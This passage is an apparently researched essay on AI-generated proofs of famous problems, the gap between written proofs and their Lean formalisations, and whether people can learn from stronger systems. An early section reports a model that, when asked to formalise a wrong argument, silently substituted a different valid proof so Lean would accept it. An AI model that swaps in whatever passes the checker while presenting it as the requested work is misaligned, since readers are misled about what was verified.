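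In early December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* reports that the institute has moved the hypothesis from its list of unsolved problems to one of "active" problems.

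### A correct Lean proof from a wrong argument

Alpöge has released his proof only as code, so there is no paper for it to contradict. More often, a solver offers both a written proof and a Lean version, and readers may assume that Lean has checked the written one. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this assumption can be wrong.

One example is the simple theorem that if x is at least −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0. A deliberately wrong proof of it rests on two false claims, that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is ever negative for these values of x. At x = 0 the expression is 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1.

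The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true. A user asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. That proof is valid, but a reader who took it as confirming the written proof would have learned a false formula.

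An AI system that translates an argument into Lean code is likely to change the argument, because it usually revises the code until Lean accepts it, and nothing tests whether the code still follows the original. If the argument is wrong and no steps are missing, a faithful translation can never pass, so the system can succeed only by changing the argument. The system may also replace a correct argument if another proof is easier to write.

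### Four derivatives or five?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a paper arguing that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, and Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. This is the proof mentioned earlier, whose written and Lean versions do not match. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two versions by hand, with help from GPT-6 Astra.

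One mismatch between the paper and the Lean code concerns a function whose rate of change in a certain direction is another function, F. The paper bounds the size of the first function and its derivatives up to order m, using the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. (A derivative measures how fast something changes, and higher orders measure changes in the rate of change.) The closest theorem in the Lean code uses derivatives of F up to order m + 5. This theorem is weaker because it requires one more order of derivatives to reach a similar conclusion.

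The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies, and recovering the unknown function can multiply the contribution of a wave of frequency k by about k. Each extra derivative of F divides the upper bound on that contribution by about k, so the bound shrinks like 1/k³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/k⁴ with five. The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, and the sum of 1/k³ over that grid is finite, so the paper's stronger claim may well be right. However, the corresponding Lean theorem does not establish it.

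Another, larger mismatch is in the step that limits the effect of differences in pressure. The code proves a different inequality from the paper's, by a different method, and doesn't use a published theorem that the paper relies on. The code would therefore still compile if the paper misused that theorem.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and two valid proofs would not be embarrassing. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. De Moura says that members of the Lean community checked the code with kernels they had built themselves, and that it passed.

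Despite the mismatch, a reader who wants to know whether the formal theorem is true can rely on the code, but a reader who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in other work has to check that part of the paper separately.

### From claim to formal statement, and from statement to verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish an author's claim, the formal version that a program checks, and the program's verdict. The verdict can be wrong because of a skipped step, a false axiom or a faulty kernel, but machine checks can almost eliminate these errors. The formal statement can also mean something different from the author's claim, and the kernel can't detect this because it has no information about what the author meant.

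Lean's default values are one source of trouble, because they can make the translation of a meaningless sentence provable. For example, "the smallest even prime above 2 is less than 5" makes no sense, because there is no such prime. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers as 0, so a direct translation becomes "0 is less than 5", which Lean can easily prove.

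A claim can also be broader than its formal statement. Alpöge's archive includes four more theorems that extend the result to the family of Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for larger families too, and the code doesn't cover those. Anyone who reports that he has proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis may therefore be claiming more than Lean has checked.

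Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, so no program can translate every text faithfully. As with the halting problem, people can still check particular cases. Experts could agree on the one-line statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, for example. Checking becomes much harder when there are many statements and few experts. Eigner and colleagues count 719 manuscripts in a release by OpenAI in October 2026, with Lean versions for about 42% of the main results. They also cite a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, mainly using other AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements. Checking with a second AI system is weak protection if both systems misread a sentence in the same way.

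A reader can test the translation by changing a condition and seeing whether the checker still accepts the proof. The theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1 requires x to be at least −1. If we replace −1 with −2, the theorem becomes false, because the expression equals −9 when x is −2. If the checker still accepted the proof, the code would be proving something other than the intended theorem, and the reader would have a definite mistake to look for. If the checker rejected it, as it should, the translation could still be unfaithful in some other way.

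### The Yang–Mills proof

The most public dispute over what a formal statement means concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Their predictions match experiments very closely, but mathematicians want a proof that the theory is consistent without any approximations. Finding one is the "existence" part of another Clay prize problem, and the "mass gap" part is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles.

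On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence, but not of the mass gap. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, quotes OpenAI as saying that its models finished a written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October. OpenAI gave its material, including a 1,147-page manuscript, to a committee of five physicists. At first it published neither the manuscript nor the code, so other mathematicians could not check the claim. A group that advises OpenAI on releasing mathematical results called for immediate publication.

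The committee said on 10 November that it was satisfied, and published about a million lines of Lean code. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee's members had checked that the code addressed the right problem. They held back the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. This was a sensible way to divide the work, because checking the proof in Lean took no understanding of physics, and the physicists could judge the statement without following all 1,147 pages.

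Woit thinks they judged it too generously. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties. A proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but little about what that limit is like. Any sequence that stays within fixed bounds contains terms that approach a limit, so the existence of such a limit may show very little. For example, the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … never settles down, but we can pick out terms that are all 1 or all −1.

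Woit harshly criticizes OpenAI's announcement, but he raises a fair question that running more kernels would not answer. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description, calls the proof a "very important milestone". The two views are compatible because a result can be a major step without meeting the conditions for the prize.

The committee released the manuscript in late November after more criticism. In another post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says that the assessments of its pure Yang–Mills material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. As the Navier–Stokes case illustrates, such agreement does not show that every argument in the manuscript is correct. The manuscript also covers more complicated theories of particles, and Woit calls the assessments of those parts highly incomplete.

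### Checking software with tests

Programmers can use proof assistants to show that software meets a specification, but seldom do. De Moura says that proving a program free of bugs used to cost ten times as much as building it, so it was worthwhile only in critical areas such as cryptography. Most developers rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result.

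A proof covers every case its statement mentions, whereas a test covers a single case. A program that sorts lists of numbers might pass a thousand tests and still crash on an empty list. Eigner and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers made the tests in a standard benchmark more thorough. A substantial share of the AI-written solutions that had counted as correct then failed.

Tests are more helpful when an existing program shows what the new one should do. One example is the July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. A port is supposed to preserve a program's behaviour, so developers can use the old version as a specification. They can run existing tests on both versions, then try new inputs and look for differences, without having to work out the right output in advance.

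This comparison can't reveal a bug that both versions share, or a difference on an input that nobody tries. It also works poorly for faults that depend on timing, such as two parts of a program changing the same data at once.

Rust's compiler can rule out some of these faults for every input. For example, it rejects ordinary Rust code that could use memory after releasing it, a common source of crashes and security holes. But programmers can mark sections as "unsafe" for operations the compiler can't verify. A port that closely copies the old program may need many such sections, which developers must again check with tests and careful reading.

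## Does a verified answer bring understanding?

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries never share a colour. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, but many complained that they had learned little from the proof about why it was true. The AI proofs of 2026 have drawn the same complaint.

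### A proof nobody could survey

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. No country on this map can have exactly three neighbours. If one did, we could merge it into a neighbour and colour the smaller map with four colours. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving the fourth for it, so the map would not need five.

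Other arrangements of countries take far more work to rule out. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 of them, showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one, and used a computer to rule them all out. This took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changes what a proof is. Mathematicians had expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could go through all of it and see that it was right. Nobody had done this for this one, so anyone who accepted it was relying on evidence that the computer worked properly, much as a chemist relies on a measuring instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs.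 He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although we have better reasons to trust computers.

One reply is that mathematicians already rely on colleagues in this way. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and few people who cite it have read them all. In 1980 Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that a long calculation by hand also requires trusting that somebody did it correctly. Paul Teller argued in the same year that surveying a proof is a way of checking it and not part of what makes it a proof. Human readers also miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood did not point out the mistake in it until eleven years later.

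These replies are convincing about whether the theorem is true, and Georges Gonthier strengthened them in 2005 by completing a version of the proof in Coq, another proof assistant. But a mathematician who relies on a colleague's theorem can usually ask the colleague why it holds, and Gonthier's work did not produce a short explanation of why four colours are enough.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

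Fields Medalist William Thurston thought the dispute over the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he attributed it to a desire to understand the proof as well as know the result. He held that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, so the number of true statements it produces is a poor measure of its progress.

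In the 1970s Thurston proved powerful theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that his papers gave only the key points and explained little of the background. Within a couple of years people began to leave the field. Thurston concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding." When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his methods, and many others took them up.

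This account relies on Thurston's memory of two fields, and people may have left the first, foliations, for another reason. He had heard that they were advising each other to avoid it because he was solving all the good problems. But his theorems were correct, and that alone was not enough to keep people working on the subject.

Famous problems attract people partly because solving them may produce new ideas. Terence Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If he is right, a proof that nobody can learn from would give them only part of what they hope for.

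### What mathematicians said about the 2026 proofs

OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper came with Lean code, so few mathematicians thought the result was wrong. Yet in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said "the paper is not written for humans".

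Part of the trouble was bad writing. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not distinguish important steps from routine ones or explain how its ideas connect with other work. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. He had been working with Alpöge on a rival solution, so he was not a neutral critic, but he admitted his own hurried paper was not well written either. All three spoke in September, only weeks after the release.

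The Riemann Hypothesis proof had no accompanying paper to criticise. Alpöge had joked about a 250,000-page prose version, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he had not wanted to attach a sloppy write-up to this problem and did not think he could produce a readable one. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote. In late November Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

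Alpöge doesn't regard the proof as finished mathematics. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, he has always thought that a proof of the hypothesis should be fairly simple, and he takes many difficult steps as a sign that mathematicians lack the right framework. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the result in many ways a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people had built, but she also stressed that mathematicians need to know why something is true.

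Caraiani's remarks and those of the number theorist Dongryul Kim come from a Financial Times article that 72news.ru summarises. Kim spoke about OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay prize problem. The conjecture concerns which features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. The result spared Kim some technical difficulties in his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood the proof by then. He could use the theorem without understanding the proof, but nobody had verified the proof, so he was also taking the risk that it was wrong.

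### Explaining the Riemann proof

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000. They also released a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with notes and a guide. Both editions prove the same five theorems. Sernau replaced definitions with what they stood for, looked for simplifications across the resulting long argument, and then condensed it again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Deleting unused code would not have shortened the proof this much. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers who tried it could remove only about 8%, and that their reduced version never compiled.

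A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day could now finish the compact edition in less than three days. But when it was released, no mathematician had read all of it, and no paper accompanied it. A shorter formal proof is still very different from an argument written for people to study (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

People have also tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three parts:

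1. Find an upper limit on a certain sum over the primes.
2. Use the limit to show that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 1/2.
3. Use the function's symmetry to rule out the zeros on the other side.

The second part uses a fairly simple idea. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the sum, and for a zero with real part b, the wave's height grows like x^b as the sum takes in primes up to x. If b were 0.6, the height at x = 10¹² would be proportional to about 16 million, compared with 1 million if b were 0.5. Because a wave goes up as well as down, a low enough upper bound on the sum rules out any wave that grows too quickly. The third part is simpler. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4 and so on, every zero to the left of 1/2 has a mirror image to the right, so ruling out zeros on the right also rules them out on the left.

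The first part is the hard one, and the published explanations don't yet cover it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, derives the hypothesis from an upper limit of this kind in a 265-page draft written with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the limit to thirteen further statements but fully proves none of them. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation but also leaves out the crucial arithmetic bound.

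Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer versions, one of 1,687 pages and another, by Naskręcki, of 1,155. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either version in full. So two weeks after the announcement, a mathematician could learn the plan of the proof and why its last steps work, but would have struggled to find a reliable human explanation of its central estimate.

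### Was understanding a by-product of checking?

Chuma and colleagues think machine checking itself contributes to this problem. They argue that when people could confirm a proof only by reading it, understanding came as a by-product. A proof assistant confirms the result without anyone having to understand it. They add that certifying a claim removes a reason to examine it.

The paper calls a result "rootless" if others can check it but nobody can follow how the solver reached it and nobody understands it well enough to extend it, teach it or judge its importance. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that all explicit knowledge rests on skills and judgements that people can't fully put into words. The paper also promotes a type of computer memory as part of the remedy, and two of its four authors work for the company that sells that memory. But readers can judge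 the claim about checking separately from the product.

Checking never guaranteed understanding. Kempe's readers went through his argument and missed the flaw for eleven years. A person can also confirm an algebraic identity term by term and still find it mysterious, as in Avigad's example of sums of two squares. But reading a proof to check it gave people a chance to understand it, and many probably did.

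In July 2026 someone used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that send each point of a space to a point in the same space. It says that if the formulas scale all small volumes by the same nonzero factor, they never send two different points to the same place. Chuma and colleagues report that a brief calculation can verify the counterexample, but that Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle".

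A count of coefficients explains his surprise. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360. The scaling factor is a polynomial of degree up to 18, with 1,330 coefficients, and all but the constant one must be zero. The 360 coefficients therefore have to satisfy 1,329 equations. Anyone can check that they do, by hand if necessary, without learning how this is possible. Checking doesn't bring understanding here because the certificate is short, as it is when someone confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

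Tao then explained the counterexample by rebuilding it from products of simpler polynomials. This made most of the cancellations unsurprising, though one cancellation still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric explanation. People did similar work on Erdős Problem 1196, which Liam Price solved with GPT-5.4 Pro in April. Two mathematicians rewrote the argument for human readers, and in May a group of eight, including Price and Tao, used its main idea to clarify related problems and give a cleaner proof of another conjecture.

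The Riemann proof is also evidence that certified results can invite study. Volunteers began to map and shorten it within days, and Rubinstein's 164-page first draft appeared the day after the announcement. The certificate probably encouraged them. Almost all claimed proofs of the hypothesis are wrong, so few people would normally spend weeks on a new one. A proof assistant also makes it safer to simplify a proof, because anyone can test whether a shorter version still works.

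But the Riemann Hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, and few results will get as much attention. Chuma and colleagues cite Tao's observation that people who obtain a solution by prompting an AI system often can't answer questions about it or give talks on it. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and fewer newcomers enter the field. OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in October, and they may go unread if nobody has to read them to find out whether they are right. The by-product claim therefore seems most accurate for results of ordinary importance, where checking used to be the main reason to read a proof closely.

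A second proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance, may offer a better comparison. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, its readers may understand it better than anyone yet understands Alpöge's, but they may need months to find out if it is wrong.

### What people lose without understanding

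A verified theorem is useful even to people who don't understand its proof. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and a correct proof would make all of them unconditional without anyone learning how it works. People who don't understand the proof mostly miss things that the theorem itself doesn't state.

Someone who has only a verified answer may not know where the result stops applying. Suppose a program has verified that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The same holds for 6, because 2 and 3 must each divide n. It fails for 12, which divides 36 = 6² but does not divide 6. A reader who knows why the rule holds for 3 can see that it works for any number not divisible by a square greater than 1. Without that reason, they have to start again with each number.

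People normally also need to understand a method to reuse it, but an AI system may be able to reuse it for them. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a larger family of zeta functions. An independent check found that the new Lean code compiles but relies on three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems. Root.cz reports that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. If the extension is right, it would suggest that a method can spread before people fully understand it, and that they would then depend on AI systems to find where else it might work.

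People who don't know why an answer passed its test can also fail to notice that the test was wrong. Suppose a hospital asks for a rota on which no nurse has two shifts at once, and a program returns a blank one. A formal proof could confirm that the rota meets the specification, but anyone who asks why there are no clashes will see the problem. In a thousand-page proof, a similar oversight in the statement being proved might show up only as a step that seems too easy or a condition the argument never uses, and only a reader who follows the argument would find that suspicious.

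### Are some answers beyond human understanding?

These losses would be permanent if some answers were too hard for any person to understand, however well explained. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligent system would make some decisions that people couldn't understand. His main analogy comes from *automata*, simple mathematical models of computers. A weak automaton can't recognise some patterns that a stronger one can.

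Balanced brackets are a standard example of a problem that a machine with fixed memory can't solve. Suppose a machine with ten internal states and no other memory reads a row of opening brackets followed by closing ones and has to decide whether the numbers match. There are eleven possible counts from 0 to 10 opening brackets, so at least two of them, say 4 and 7, must leave the machine in the same state. If four closing brackets follow, the machine gives the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. A machine that can store one mark for each opening bracket avoids this mistake. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence is similar, since people can hold about seven items in short-term memory and a machine might hold a trillion.

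The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person can write things down and, with enough paper and time, follow the steps of any program a computer can run. Yampolskiy accepts that in theory people, given infinite time, belong to the same class of automata as the machines, but argues that they would fall short in practice.

He also argues that explanations face a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. If a system uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage, an explanation that mentions two of them is inaccurate, and one that lists all hundred with their weights helps nobody. The difficulty is real, but his argument sets a very high standard for understanding. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved a loan £5,000 smaller understands something true and useful about the decision without knowing all the weights.

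In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view, that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. He thinks people are universal explainers, much as computers are universal because they can run any program given enough memory and time. If someone lacks the memory or speed to follow an explanation, notebooks and machines can make up the difference. He likens the claim that some explicable things will always be beyond us to an appeal to the supernatural.

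Deutsch's argument needs more than the universality of computers. A person who carried out every step of Lean's kernel by hand on all 17 million lines would know that the Riemann proof was valid but would not understand it. Deutsch can reply that people also create new explanations, which takes more than following steps. But no one has proved that this ability is unlimited, though the automata don't show that it has a limit.

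A middle view is that the limit on understanding is the length of an explanation and the time it takes to absorb. Some short theorems have proofs far too long for anyone to read, and some have proofs too long for even a much faster machine. To see why, suppose a computer could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether a statement is provable by trying every possible text up to that limit. It could also decide whether any program halts, because the record of a halting program's run is a proof that it halts. Turing showed that no program can do this, so no computer can calculate such a limit.

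This view fits the evidence best, but we can't use it to predict which results people will remain unable to understand. The length of a first proof may be a poor guide, since the Riemann proof was cut by more than 99% of its lines in five days. The four-colour proof has been harder to shorten. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list of arrangements to 633, which is still too many for most people to work through, and nobody has found a generally accepted proof that doesn't need a computer. A reader can still learn how the proof works, and why a country with three neighbours can always be coloured, without going through the list.

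## Can people learn what a stronger system has found?

Chess and Go players have had longer than anyone else to learn from solvers that nobody can beat. Chess programs overtook the best players in the 1990s, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Games also suit research on this question because players record every move and a strong program can estimate how good each one was.

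Training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 Elo points a year, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). A player rated 11 points above an opponent should score about 51.6% against them, so one year's gain is small. If the gain continued for ten years, it would reach 110 points, a large advantage with an expected score of about 65%.

Players have usually learned from these programs by asking about particular positions and looking for patterns in the answers. They may miss ideas they wouldn't think to ask about.

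### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers. The researchers studied a layer whose list has 16,384 numbers. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers, and that the weighted total measures how strongly the concept is present. AlphaZero explores many continuations from a position and prefers one. The researchers looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation a higher total than a rejected one at every step, while using as few of the numbers as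 possible.

Suppose the list had only three numbers, and the preferred line led to (2, 5, 1) and the rejected line to (2, 3, 4). A weight of 1 on the second number separates them, because 5 is more than 3. A weight of −1 on the third number would also work, because −1 is more than −4. Comparing the preferred line with more rejected lines helps narrow the choice of weights. The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, because the ideas behind those differences probably appeared late in its training.

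Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. The researchers chose a version that rarely picked the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. They compared its progress with that of a version trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

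The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in grandmasters' games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. The surviving concepts were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, though some player may still have thought of them before.

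### Testing four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

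| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. But an average of 0.85 from eight rises, three ties and two falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. A gain this large would still rarely occur by chance, but the estimate is much less precise than the paper suggests.

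In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first attacks with the bishop, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This apparent detour works because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. White can then come out ahead by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that chess teachers normally warn against. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but solved two of four new ones after seeing AlphaZero's lines.

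The experiment had no control group that attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players already search for such moves. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

The grandmasters did better at solving new problems, which is one test of understanding. It is less clear that anyone could say what they had learned. Schut and colleagues themselves wrote the descriptions of the concepts, and they warn that the descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. The first filter also excluded almost everything that the student program couldn't learn from examples, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire.

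### Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more players but involves no teaching experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The study scored each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's best move would give a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

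The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. For each game, Shin and colleagues also found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. These novel moves began to come earlier in the game, even though the growing stock of past games should have made them come later.

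Novel moves also improved more than familiar ones. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, the researchers' figures imply that familiar moves gained about 0.6 points and novel moves about 1.1. Before the programs, a novel move scored about 0.6 points less than a familiar one. Afterwards it still scored less, but only by about 0.1.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' openings. Move quality rose even among the roughly 60% of human moves that didn't match KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21, and for replies made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. To check the rise in novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if they had been played before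 2016. Human play after that date still looked just as novel.

These tests make it unlikely that professionals were only reciting openings, but they don't show how much the players understood. A player may know a good reply to the stones in one corner even if the whole board is new. A player may also have learned a move from a program even if it differs from KataGo's first choice, because it could be the program's second choice. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never used the programs, although the timing makes the programs the most likely cause.

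### Passing on a machine's strategy

*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with the control group that the chess experiment lacked. The 1,155 participants played a game on networks of 12 nodes joined by links. Each move along a link added or subtracted points, and players had ten moves to score as many as possible. A cautious player could collect 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. But a player who accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and finish with up to 7 × 400 − 150 = 2,650. People tend to avoid early losses, so few were likely to find this strategy. A small program found it after about five minutes of training.

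The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's solutions, copied them and tried the same networks alone. They then had to solve new networks without help.

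In the groups without programs, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In the groups that began with programs, it always reached at least one person in the next generation, and in 9 of the 15 groups it lasted until the final generation, four generations after the programs. These figures are based on the best players in each generation, so they don't show that everybody learned the strategy. When the researchers asked people in these groups how they had played, between 30% and 50% described the strategy in words.

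This is strong evidence that people can learn something from a machine that they would almost never find alone, and can teach it to others. But the strategy can be stated in one sentence, "accept losses early", and nobody has yet found a sentence that conveys the central step of the Riemann proof. In pilot studies, people failed to learn strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves.

The participants could also see the scores of the teachers they could copy. About 90% of those who could choose a program did so, because the programs had the highest scores. In a computer simulation of the experiment, adding programs did not help the strategy spread when learners picked teachers at random. A mathematician or doctor who wants to learn from an AI system may have no such score to go by.

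### When the system supplies the answer

Students who use AI systems to do their exercises often learn less. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who had GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice than those who didn't, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it.

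The researchers also tested a tutor that gave hints but withheld answers. Students who used it did not suffer the same loss (Osano, 2026, *Ascertaining Learning*), so simply having an AI system available is unlikely to have caused the harm.

Other randomised experiments found similar effects. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. AI help improved their work at first, but once they lost it, they did worse on their own and gave up more readily. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI lowered developers' average quiz scores on a programming library they were learning.

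How people ask for help also matters. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used an AI assistant more when each request cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse after losing access to the assistant. People who struggle are more likely to ask, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking caused the worse performance. The paper puts more weight on how much people kept thinking for themselves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of Connect Four and Othello players, cites an analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain their own reasoning moderately improved learning.

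These results probably differ from those in chess because students can copy GPT-4's answer, while chess players still have to do the work themselves. A chess computer usually replaces the opponent, so the player has to choose every move, and contests ban computers, so players have a reason to learn to manage without them. The grandmasters tried each puzzle before they saw AlphaZero's answer. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants saw the solution first, but had to play the network themselves before they received feedback.

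Prior skill may matter too. In another experiment cited in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, working with AI for three months improved patent lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group. They may have known enough to judge which of the system's suggestions were worth learning. Grandmasters have a similar advantage, so their success is weak evidence that a beginner could learn from the same examples.

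### Skill loss among trained doctors

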